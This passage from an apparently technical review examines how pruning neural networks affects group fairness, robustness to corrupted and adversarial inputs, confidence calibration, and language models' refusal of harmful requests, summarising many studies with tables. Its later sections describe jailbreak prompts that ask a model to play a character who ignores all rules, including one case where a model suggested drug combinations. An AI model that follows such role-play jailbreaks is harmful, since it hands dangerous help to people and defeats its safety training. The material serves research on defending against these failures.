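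The curvature term depends partly on how close a group's examples lie to the decision boundary, where the network switches from one answer to another. For a two-class network that gives an example a probability *p*, the bound on λₐ contains *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the network is undecided (*p* = 0.5) and about 0.01 when *p* = 0.99. A group with many borderline examples is therefore more vulnerable to harm from pruning.

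The formula only limits how much a group's loss can rise. It ignores the direction of the change, which might even lower the small group's loss, so the argument depends on experiments. Tran and colleagues trained a network to predict ethnicity from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. As they pruned it, accuracy stayed steady or rose for the largest group, "White" (42% of the data), and fell sharply for the smallest, "Others" (7%), which had started lower. However, the network was predicting the group itself, so a pruned network that defaulted to the most common label in uncertain cases would produce the same pattern.

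In another of their tests, a small network again predicted ethnicity, but they compared its accuracy across age groups. Without any correction, the gap between the best and worst age groups shrank from 17.9 percentage points at 30% sparsity to 13.4 at 90%. Their remedy is to train the pruned network while requiring every group to have the same average loss. At 90% sparsity, this cut the gap to 5 points but lowered overall accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%.

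### High sparsity with little added bias

In other experiments on CelebA, bias hardly rose until pruning had removed more than nine tenths of the weights. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, trained networks to predict at once all 40 of CelebA's labels, such as wavy hair or a big nose. They measured bias amplification, or how far a network exaggerates a link in the data. If women make up 80% of the people with wavy hair in the test photographs but 85% of the people the network labels as wavy-haired, bias amplification is 5 percentage points.

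Dense networks already amplified bias. Pruning added little up to 90% sparsity, slightly more between 90% and 95%, and clearly more above 95%. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the increase, since accuracy was 90.4% for the dense network and 91.5% at 99% sparsity.

Iofinova and colleagues attribute their better results to ranking weights across the whole network instead of within each layer, and to training for longer. Predicting many labels together also mattered. A dense network trained only to recognize oval faces had a bias amplification of 15 points with respect to sex, compared with 4 points for the network trained on all labels. Pruning the oval-face network hardly changed its bias amplification.

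The bias rose along with uncertainty. The share of predictions with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 roughly doubled from the dense network to 99.5% sparsity. The dense network gave the rarer answer only 90% as often as it was true, and at 99.5% sparsity this fell to 81%. Moving the cut-off for each label, so that the network gave each answer about as often as it was true, almost eliminated bias amplification up to 90% sparsity. This correction needs no information about sex or age. At 99.5% sparsity, having people label the 5% of photographs on which the *dense* network was least certain reduced the remaining bias by 23%.

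A 90% limit doesn't carry over to language models. These image classifiers kept training as weights were removed, and their task was easy enough to do with 1% of the weights. One-shot pruning ruins a language model long before 90% of its weights are gone.

### Stereotyped answers from language models

Studies of language models usually measure stereotyping instead of each group's error rate. In the benchmark BBQ, some questions leave out the information needed to answer them. The model might be given a text about a young man and an old man in a computer shop and asked which of them needed help. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype.

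Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, put 12,148 such questions to Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, all in versions trained to follow instructions. The questions covered age, gender identity, race, religion and socioeconomic status. They removed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the weights at random, by magnitude or with Wanda. With the three dense models, this made 39 versions, and each answered every question five times, for almost 2.4 million answers in total. These are the results for Wanda:

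| Model | Perplexity, dense | 50% | 70% | Stereotyped answers, dense | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.94 | 13.10 | 67.71 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.37 | 4.52 | 7.12 | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44 | 5.66 | 19.40 | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

When Mistral was pruned to 50% sparsity, its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but its stereotyped answers rose by 83.7%. Rath and Maliakkal use the term "Smart Pruning Paradox" for their finding that the pruning method that best preserves language ability also amplifies bias the most.

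The results for the other two models don't support such a general claim. At 50% sparsity, Wanda left the rate of stereotyped answers almost unchanged in Gemma and Phi. In Phi, magnitude pruning raised the rate to 34% and random pruning raised it to 32%, so Wanda was by far the safest of the three methods. Wanda produced the most stereotyped answers only in Mistral.

At 70% sparsity, the rate rose in all three models, but it came close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among three answers. The full breakdown shows how much of the rise comes from guessing. Its last column covers only answers in which the model chose a person.

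| Version | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Against the stereotype | Stereotyped, when it chose a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, dense | 92.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 92% |
| Gemma, 70% | 33.7% | 33.2% | 33.1% | 50% |
| Mistral, dense | 60.5% | 28.2% | 11.3% | 71% |
| Mistral, 70% | 26.5% | 40.5% | 33.0% | 55% |
| Phi, dense | 79.8% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 74% |
| Phi, 70% | 27.0% | 38.1% | 34.9% | 52% |

Gemma gave the three answers almost equally often, as a model would if it guessed. All three models had largely lost the ability to indicate that the text gave no answer. When they chose a person, they favoured the stereotype less than before pruning, but a user would still see many more stereotyped answers, mostly because of this lost ability.

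At 50% sparsity, Mistral gave the stereotyped answer 51.9% of the time, far more than the one third expected from guessing. The share of "unknown" answers fell steadily as sparsity rose, so at 50% it was at least the 26.5% seen at 70%, which leaves at most 21.6% for answers against the stereotype. When the pruned Mistral chose a person, it therefore chose the stereotyped one at least about 71% of the time, which is about the dense model's rate or higher. Pruning made the model choose a person without evidence more often, and it still favored the stereotyped one.

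Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda keeps the weights that are most active on ordinary text and removes those that help a model recognize unanswerable questions. This is plausible for Mistral but doesn't explain why Gemma and Phi barely changed at the same sparsity. Mistral may have been more vulnerable because it output "unknown" least often before pruning.

### Changes hidden by the average

In the same experiment, Rath and Maliakkal took the questions to which a dense model never gave the stereotyped answer in five attempts, and counted how many got that answer at least once after pruning with Wanda.

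| Model | Questions | 10% sparsity | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11,564 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 58.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 8,632 | 0.8% | 6.7% | 41.1% | 55.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10,393 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 47.8% |

This count is most informative for Phi at 50% sparsity. Its overall rate of stereotyped answers fell slightly, yet about 800 questions (7.9%) that had never drawn a stereotyped answer before pruning did so afterwards. Improvements on other questions offset these in the overall rate, much as newly right and newly wrong answers cancelled out in Dutta and colleagues' results. Chance variation between runs probably explains only a small part of the 7.9%, since the figure was 1.1% at 10% sparsity.

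The high figures at 70% sparsity add little evidence of new stereotypes, because random guessing could also produce them. A question counts if the model gives a stereotyped answer in at least one of five attempts. If the model guessed at random on each attempt, with a one-in-three chance of a stereotyped answer, 1 − (2/3)⁵ = 87% of questions would count. If it guessed once and repeated that answer, 33% would. All three results lie between those values.

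Rath and Maliakkal also tested whether this pruning saved storage or time on an Apple computer, an example of the small devices for which people recommend it. It increased stereotyped answers without saving either. The files stayed at 18.5, 14.5 and 7.7 GB at every sparsity, and the time per question stayed at about 0.46, 0.27 and 0.16 seconds.

### Adding stereotypes to the pruning objective

If pruning damages how a model treats different groups, the pruning method could try to protect that behaviour directly. Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, change SparseGPT's layer-wise goal for this purpose. Their calibration data consists of paired sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. If *X*₀ and *X*₁ hold a layer's inputs for the two sentences, the method minimizes

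$$\tfrac12\lVert (W-\widehat W)X_0\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert (W-\widehat W)X_1\rVert^2+\lVert (W-\widehat W)(X_0-X_1)\rVert^2$$

The first two terms keep the layer's output close to the original for each sentence, as in SparseGPT. The third keeps the *difference* between the two outputs close to the original. The matrix that SparseGPT uses to score and adjust weights becomes

$$H=X_0X_0^\top+X_1X_1^\top+2\,(X_0-X_1)(X_0-X_1)^\top$$

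and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

Suppose a neuron has two weights of 1, and its inputs are (3, 2) for one sentence and (3, −2) for the other. Only the second input depends on the group. SparseGPT scores the weights at 3² + 3² = 18 and 2² + 2² = 8, so it removes the second. The new term adds nothing to the first score and 2 × 4² = 32 to the second. The scores are now 18 and 40, so the method removes the first weight and keeps the second, whose input depends on the group.

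Proskurina and colleagues tested nine models, mainly on UnQover, another set of questions that don't give enough information to answer them. The table shows how often two of the models correctly chose "not stated". The dense Llama-3.1-8B did so 30.1% of the time, and the dense Qwen-2.5-7B did so 73.2% of the time.

| Weights removed | Llama, SparseGPT | Llama, Debias-SparseGPT | Qwen, SparseGPT | Qwen, Debias-SparseGPT |
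|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, anywhere | 27.3% | 34.9% | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| 25%, one in every four neighbours | 35.6% | 60.5% | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| 50%, anywhere | 27.4% | 28.6% | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| 50%, 2:4 pattern | 31.6% | 31.6% | 28.5% | 24.9% |

Llama's rise to 60.5% is unusually large. When one in every four weights was removed, all nine models did better on UnQover than they did when pruned with SparseGPT, but the median gain was about 3 points. On BBQ, five models improved and four got worse, which doesn't fit the claim of consistent improvement on both tests.

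The method's goal doesn't explain Llama's result either, because the method tries to preserve the dense model's behaviour, including any bias, yet the pruned model chose "not stated" twice as often. Proskurina and colleagues point to the dense Llama's uncertainty as an explanation. Even when it was right, it gave its answer an average probability of only 55%, compared with 96% for Qwen. Small changes to the weights could therefore change many of Llama's answers, and on UnQover most of the answers that changed happened to become correct.

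The method does little harm to performance when it removes few weights. With one in four removed, Llama's perplexity was 8.19 instead of 8.17, and its MMLU score was slightly higher than with SparseGPT. Pruning needs about the same memory and computation as before, plus a set of paired sentences. But the gains are smallest, or negative, in the 2:4 pattern, which is the one that standard GPU hardware can speed up. In that pattern, Qwen's MMLU score was also lower with the new method (48.2%) than with SparseGPT (50.4%).

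Part of that problem was the calibration data, which consisted entirely of short sentences about stereotypes. Adding 256 ordinary chat dialogues raised Qwen's UnQover score in the 2:4 pattern from 28.5% to 42.5% with SparseGPT and from 24.9% to 47.3% with Debias-SparseGPT, though both remained far below the dense model's 73.2%. The more varied text thus improved SparseGPT's score by 14 points, and Debias-SparseGPT's new term added about 5 more. By contrast, *Less Is More?* (2025), which measured whether pruned models summarize different opinions fairly, found that the pruning method mattered more than the calibration data.

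## Are pruned models less reliable on unusual or hostile inputs?

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a good score on it doesn't guarantee good answers on other data. A network that recognizes clean photographs may fail on blurred or noisy ones, which researchers call shifted inputs. It may also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to cause an error. Even if a model's answers remain accurate, the probabilities it assigns to them may be unreliable. A well-calibrated model is right on about 90% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 90%.

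### Noise, blur and other shifted inputs

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, measured how much of an image classifier they could remove before its error rate rose more than 0.5 percentage points above the unpruned network's. They tested on clean images and on copies with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage. They removed small weights, or filters with small weights, in repeated rounds and fully retrained the network after each one. The table gives the highest sparsity that stayed within the 0.5-point limit. The last network was trained on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10.

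| Network | Weights, clean images | Weights, corrupted images | Filters, clean images | Filters, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG-16 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 85.8% | 63.6% | 13.7% | 13.5% |

A developer who tested ResNet-20 only on clean images would conclude that removing 85% of its weights was safe, but the average safe level for corrupted images was 18 points lower. JPEG compression hardly changed the safe level, while three kinds of random noise reduced it to nearly zero, so almost any pruning did some harm.

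These limits make the damage look larger than it is, because 0.5 points is a strict margin and accuracy on corrupted images varied more from one training run to the next. Liebenwein and colleagues also measured how much more corruption raises a pruned network's error than a dense network's. If corruption raises the dense network's error from 8% to 25% and the pruned network's from 8% to 27%, the extra error is 2 points. In ResNet-20, the extra error reached just over 2 points when they removed weights and just over 3 when they removed filters.

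Some pruned networks do better than dense ones on corrupted images. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, pruned five CIFAR-10 networks to between 50% and 95% sparsity with six methods, and the results depended on the method:

- Pruning once and fine-tuning, or pruning gradually during training, lowered accuracy on corrupted images, especially at high sparsity.
- Rewinding methods, which restart training after each round from earlier weights or just from the earlier learning rate, moderately raised accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.
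- Two methods that never train the weights, and instead search a random network for a good mask, gave the largest gains on corrupted images, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on clean ones. At high sparsity, they worked better in larger networks.

Diffenderfer and colleagues conclude that earlier negative results came from unsuitable pruning methods. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Liebenwein and colleagues restarted the full learning-rate schedule after every round, which is essentially one of the two rewinding methods that did well in the later experiments.

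Network size explains part of the difference. ResNet-20 is small, while the much wider WRN16-8 could be pruned nearly as heavily for corrupted images as for clean ones. But VGG-16 also had more weights than it needed for clean images, and its safe-sparsity limit was still 17 points lower for corrupted ones. The measures also differ. Diffenderfer and colleagues averaged accuracy over 15 types of corruption, so a gain on blurred images could offset a loss on noisy ones. A safe-sparsity limit for each type does not count such gains. Diffenderfer and colleagues say they don't know why only some methods help.

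Training on corrupted images makes pruning safer. When Liebenwein and colleagues added nine types of corruption to the training images, they could again prune about 85% of ResNet-20's weights. The limit remained lower for some types of corruption left out of training, even though these were broadly similar to those included. Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on randomly altered images and pruned it to 96% sparsity. It scored 91.2% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, over 2 points more than a dense network of another design with the same kind of training. Because the designs differed, pruning may not explain the higher score.

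Liebenwein and colleagues advise against any pruning where inputs may shift unexpectedly. Their results for WRN16-8 suggest this is too strict for some networks, but the clean test did not show that VGG-16 would be so much more fragile.

### Attacks on image classifiers

An attack on an image classifier usually has a limit on how much it may change each pixel, such as 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeatedly computes and applies the small change to the pixels that would raise the loss most, each time bringing any pixel that exceeds the limit back within it. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. True robust accuracy may be lower than the measured figure, because a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed.

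There are reasons to expect pruning to help and reasons to expect it to harm. If an attacker can change each input of a neuron by at most ε, the neuron's sum changes by at most

$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1|+|w_2|+\dots+|w_n|)$$

The top row of the 4-by-4 matrix has weights of 0.9, −0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, so the limit is 2.1ε. The 2:4 version keeps only 0.9 and 0.7, so its limit is 1.6ε. But removing weights can also move the network's normal output closer to the point where its answer changes, and retraining can enlarge the weights that remain. A network also needs more capacity to classify every slightly altered copy of an image correctly than to classify the image alone. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Zöllner, 2023) describes larger capacity as a known way to improve robustness.

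Experiments have not settled whether pruning makes networks less robust. Liebenwein and colleagues list two earlier studies in which pruned networks were at least as robust as unpruned ones and three in which they were less robust. *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that methods for shrinking models generally lowered robustness, although some may help against very small changes to the input.

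Some reported gains in robustness may not be real, because compression can make a network's gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the inputs that would fool it. A gradient-based attack can then fail where another kind would succeed, an effect called gradient masking. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) cites evidence of it in networks quantized to binary weights.

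### Choosing the mask under attack

Ordinary training gives almost no protection against these attacks. In *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020), an ordinarily trained VGG-16 classified 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The usual defence is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and trains it to classify the altered images correctly. This raised the VGG-16's accuracy on attacked images to 51.9% but lowered its accuracy on clean images to 82.7%.

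Magnitude pruning ignores attacks when it chooses which weights to remove. HYDRA includes them in the choice of mask:

$$\min_{m}\;\text{average of}\;\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L(\theta\odot m;\,x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{with at most } k \text{ ones in } m$$

Here θ holds the trained weights, *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and δ the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause, which the program estimates by running an attack. A program can't adjust a mask of ones and zeros gradually, so Sehwag and colleagues work with importance scores:

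1. Train the dense network adversarially.
2. Give every weight a starting score proportional to its value.
3. Run attacked images through the network using only the *k* weights whose scores have the largest absolute values. Update all the scores to lower the loss, but leave the weights unchanged. A weight that is currently out of use can return if its score rises enough.
4. After 20 passes through the training data, fix the mask and train the remaining weights adversarially.

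The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The last column is for sparse networks that started from random weights.

| Sparsity | HYDRA | Magnitude pruning | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 82.7% / 51.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 74.7% / 45.6% |
| 95% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 71.5% / 42.3% |
| 99% | 73.2% / 41.7% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

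HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning is modest at 90% sparsity and large at 99%. The advantage depends on the starting scores in step 2. With random starting scores, robust accuracy at 90% sparsity was only about 45%, lower than with magnitude pruning. Sehwag and colleagues also tried much longer attacks and attacks that use no gradients. The pruned networks were about as robust to these as the dense ones, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the results.

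Networks pruned with HYDRA still lose a good deal of robust accuracy on harder tasks. The robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained adversarially on ImageNet fell from 32.0% to 21.4% at 95% sparsity. Removing whole filters does more harm than removing individual weights. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half of VGG-16's filters, robust accuracy fell from about 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and to 34.7% with magnitude pruning.

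In another experiment, they took the ordinary VGG-16 that had failed on every attacked image and used HYDRA to choose which half of its weights to keep, without changing their values. The resulting network had a robust accuracy of 43.5%. Robustness at a given sparsity can therefore depend heavily on which weights pruning removes, which may be one reason earlier studies disagreed.

### Altered text and language models

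An attacker working with text has to replace words or rephrase, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can. In one example from *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025), translating a programming request into German and back replaced "given" with "specified". The paper found that quantization often made code-writing models more robust to such changes. *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) extends the question to pruning and distillation in language models for code.

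The most direct comparison for general language models comes from Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (small language models). They pruned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and tested them on parts of TrustLLM, a collection of tests for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. The robustness score averages accuracy on altered text and on unfamiliar kinds of input. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, and its last column averages the ethics, privacy and robustness scores.

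| Version | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Overall | Without fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 81.3% | 49.2% | 71.6% | 36.0% | 59.5% | 67.4% |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 80.1% | 46.1% | 60.6% | 44.1% | 57.7% | 62.2% |
| Wanda, unstructured | 77.2% | 51.6% | 61.0% | 31.8% | 55.4% | 63.3% |
| SparseGPT, 4:8 | 76.7% | 53.4% | 54.9% | 44.1% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| Wanda, 4:8 | 75.0% | 48.7% | 57.3% | 46.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
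| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 66.0% | 47.8% | 56.8% | 44.7% | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 59.6% | 42.2% | 47.3% | 72.0% | 55.3% | 49.7% |

The 2:4 and 4:8 versions are 50% sparse by definition, but Lin and colleagues don't state the sparsity of the unstructured ones. Robustness fell in all 18 pruned versions of the three models, by 4 to 24 points. The 2:4 pattern always had a lower overall score than 4:8, but it had lower robustness in only four of six comparisons.

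The pruned models may score lower on altered text because they have lost ability in general, rather than because the alterations affect them more. Von Rad and colleagues found that robustness closely followed ability in compressed models. To tell these explanations apart, Lin and colleagues would have to compare the drop in score from ordinary to altered text before and after pruning, as Liebenwein and colleagues did for images.

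The fairness scores are hard to interpret. Pruning Llama to the 2:4 pattern with Wanda raised its fairness score from 36.0% to 72.0% but lowered its ethics score by 22 points. Among dense models, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 71.8% on fairness, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B scored only 28.3%. One possible explanation is that part of the test measures whether a model shows a preference in subjective choices, so a weaker model may look fair because it doesn't express a clear preference. Rath and Maliakkal's heavily pruned models also favoured stereotypes less when their answers were close to random.

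This oddity distorts the overall score, on which the 2:4 Wanda version lost only 4 points and did better than the 2:4 SparseGPT version. With fairness excluded, the Wanda version lost 18 points and was clearly the worst of the six.

Lin and colleagues advise against using pruned models where trustworthiness matters, because unstructured pruning saves little time and the pruning patterns that save more lower the scores. Their robustness results support this advice. Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.1% before compression, 68% with 4-bit quantization and between 53% and 61% after pruning. They tested no models retrained after pruning, so the advice may not apply to those.

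### How far to trust the model's confidence

A common measure of confidence calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compares confidence with accuracy in each group:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_g-\text{average confidence}_g\bigr|$$

where *n*_g is the number of answers in group *g* and *n* the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them (80%) right, and gives 40 answers with 65% confidence and gets 26 (65%) right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

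Pruning can change a model's confidence without changing its answers. If it changes the raw scores of two possible answers from 10 and 9 to 12 and 9, the model still gives the first answer, but that answer's probability rises from 73% to 95%.

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models, starting with those that changed their input least. Removing eight usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 points on eight question sets. Calibration worsened on all eight sets for Llama 2 7B, on seven for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on five for Qwen3-4B and on four for Qwen3-8B. Calibration sometimes changed sharply while accuracy stayed about the same, mostly on tests with very short answers.

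The Qwen models became better calibrated at classifying text as positive or negative, but better calibration doesn't always mean a better model. A model that guesses between two answers with 50% confidence, and is right half the time, is perfectly calibrated. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models' confidence and accuracy may have fallen together. They didn't test Wanda or SparseGPT, which may affect confidence differently.

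Recalibration can make a pruned classifier's uncertainty reliable again, though this has a drawback. In *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026) use conformal prediction, in which the classifier returns a set of possible labels that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. They give each label *y* the score *s* = −log *p*(*y*), which is low for likely labels. They compute this score for the correct labels of 1,024 examples not used in pruning, and take the 923rd smallest as the cut-off. For a new input, the classifier returns every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

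This works for any fixed model, however badly pruning has damaged it, but a worse model has to return larger sets. Shihab and colleagues had RoBERTa, a small language model, sort texts into 14 categories. Magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity lowered its accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.4%, but the average set grew from 1.43 labels to 2.31. For Qwen2.5-1.5B pruned with Wanda, the average set held 11.2 of the 14 labels, too many to be of much use.

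To keep the sets smaller, Shihab and colleagues add a term to the pruning method's importance score:

$$w^2\cdot\text{average of}\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial w}\right)^2$$

The term protects weights whose removal would change *s* most. With it, RoBERTa's average set shrank to 1.88 labels and Qwen's to 9.0, though Qwen's accuracy fell from 31.0% to 29.5%. For the correct label, *s* is the ordinary training loss, so the term closely resembles the slope-based score in LLM-Pruner. In a direct comparison on Qwen, adding an ordinary slope-based score to Wanda produced an average set almost as small, at 9.2 labels, and higher accuracy.

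The 90% guarantee is an average over all inputs, so the sets may miss the right label much more often for a small group. It also holds only if new inputs resemble the examples used to set the cut-off, so it no longer holds if a developer sets the cut-off on clean text and users send text full of typing errors.

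## Does pruning weaken a language model's refusal of harmful requests?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, usually in a separate stage after the main training. The text a model first learns from includes insults, insecure code and instructions for crimes, and the model can reproduce any of it. For safety training, developers collect requests with two answers each, such as a refusal and a set of harmful instructions, and mark the better one. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, describe two ways to train on these pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns which answers people prefer, and its scores guide the language model's training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the second model and minimizes

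$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

For a harmful request *x*, *y*_c is the refusal and *y*_r the harmful answer. π is the probability the model gives an answer, and π_ref is that probability before safety training. The constant β sets how strongly each pair counts, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ). At the start, π/π_ref is 1 for both answers, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the loss falls to −log 0.8 = 0.22 with β = 1. The model may still be able to write the harmful answer, so damage to its refusals could bring that answer back.

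### Why pruning might hit refusals hardest

Refusal can depend on a small share of a model's neurons, but that alone wouldn't make it fragile under ordinary pruning. Removing half of all weights at random would remove about half of the weights behind refusals and about half of those behind arithmetic or grammar. Pruning should weaken refusal more than other abilities mainly if its importance scores are too low for the weights behind refusals.

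Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, argue that pruning methods remove the weights behind refusals but leave the model fluent, because safety is a tiny part of its training compared with general language and the methods treat those weights as redundant. They tested quantization but not pruning, so their claim about pruning remains a hypothesis.

Calibration data could cause such a mistake. Suppose one input to a layer has a size of 1 on every token, and another has a size of 5 on tokens in harmful requests and 0 elsewhere. If one calibration token in 10,000 belongs to a harmful request, the second input's root-mean-square size is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. Wanda would then give a weight on that input one-twentieth the score of an equal weight on the first, and would probably remove it. If harmful requests made up half the calibration text, the second input's size would be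 3.5, and Wanda would probably keep the weight.

### Evidence in both directions

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models with five compression methods. Quantization to 4 bits preserved the models' trustworthiness, but pruning clearly lowered it, even at 50% sparsity. The paper also reports that tests of ordinary performance did not reveal the loss. Its measure of trustworthiness also covers matters such as ethics and fairness, so this result is not specifically about refusal.

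Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) tested refusal directly in *Pruning for Protection* and found that light pruning increased it. They wrote 225 harmful requests and put each into ten jailbreak prompts, which surround a request with text meant to make the model comply, for example by asking it to play a character who ignores all rules. They used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention weights in three models with 7 billion weights each.

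Llama 2 Chat, the only one of the three models that had gone through RLHF, improved most, with its refusal rate rising by 8.5% on average across five kinds of request. The benefit peaked at 20% sparsity, and at 30% the model refused less often than before pruning. Vicuna 1.3 also improved up to 20%, while Mistral, which had refused least to begin with, hardly changed. The pruning was very light because it removed only attention weights. These make up about a third of Llama 2 7B, so removing 20% of them takes out only about 6% of the model.

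Hasan and colleagues' two other tests add little evidence. When they put requests from another collection into the same jailbreak prompts, the dense Llama refused 5,699 of 5,720 and the 20% sparse version refused 5,706, a difference that chance could explain. They also ran an automated attack on ten requests, which succeeded four times against the dense model, never at 30% sparsity, and four times at 40%. They call the result at 30% statistically significant, with a *p*-value of 0.03, but a two-sided exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives about 0.09.

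Most later results suggest that pruning weakens refusals. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found that magnitude pruning also weakened refusals, most of all in small models, and that the loss depended on how developers had trained the model for safety. *SafeStart* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models become less safe when they run fewer experts to save time.

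### What a single safety score hides

UniComp, von Rad and colleagues' comparison of compression methods, found mixed results. After Wanda removed 50% of each model's weights, Llama-3.1-8B's safety score was 101% of its score before pruning, but Qwen-2.5-7B's was 77%.

The score, calculated the same way as UniComp's ability scores, combines three tests. One contains direct requests for help with misuse, and another contains jailbreak prompts. The third, XSTest, checks whether a model mistakes harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a Python program, for harmful ones.

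| Version | Misuse refused | Jailbreaks resisted | XSTest | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dense | 87.0% | 87.0% | 57.0% | 100% |
| Llama, Wanda, 50% | 77.9% | 91.0% | 61.5% | 101% |
| Llama, SparseGPT, 50% | 80.1% | 87.1% | 63.0% | 101% |
| Llama, Wanda, 2:4 | 59.5% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 96% |
| Llama, SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68.3% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 99% |
| Qwen, dense | 91.0% | 87.0% | 54.0% | 100% |
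| Qwen, Wanda, 50% | 85.9% | 35.0% | 51.5% | 77% |
| Qwen, SparseGPT, 50% | 81.9% | 35.0% | 56.5% | 78% |
| Qwen, Wanda, 2:4 | 83.8% | 81.9% | 44.0% | 89% |
| Qwen, SparseGPT, 2:4 | 79.4% | 81.9% | 51.5% | 92% |

With Wanda at 50% sparsity, Llama's safety score was 101%, but its refusal of direct misuse requests fell by 9 points. Gains on the other two tests offset that loss. In the 2:4 pattern, refusal of direct misuse requests fell by 27 points, yet the safety score was still 96%. All eight pruned versions refused fewer of these requests than their dense models did.

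The jailbreak column, which accounts for nearly all of Qwen's drop to 77%, may contain errors. Three of the pruned Llama models score exactly 90.97%, and three compressed Qwen models, including one made by distillation, score exactly 35.00%. The test has 1,300 prompts, so different models should rarely match to two decimal places. The column also shows 50% unstructured pruning doing far more harm than the stricter 2:4 pattern, which would be odd. Without this column, Qwen pruned with Wanda at 50% would keep about 95% of its safety score and Llama about 99%.

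These doubts also apply to UniComp's finding that safety does not follow retained ability. The rank correlation of −0.04 is for the combined safety score only, and the correlations for truthfulness, robustness and ethics were 0.73 to 0.90. On direct misuse requests alone, every quantized version of both models refused more often than every pruned version. The four pruned Llama models ranked in the same order on these requests as on knowledge, so for Llama at least, direct refusals declined along with ability.

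The difference between direct requests and jailbreaks may also explain Hasan and colleagues' result, since all their prompts were jailbreaks. A jailbreak contains elaborate instructions, and a pruned model may follow them less well. In one of their examples, the dense Llama played a rule-breaking character and suggested drug combinations, while the pruned model dropped the role after a few words and refused. Hasan and colleagues similarly suggest that pruning makes the model's attention less easily distracted by the surrounding text. If so, pruning could make jailbreaks fail more often while weakening the refusal of plain requests.

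### Damaged models, cautious models and mistaken judges

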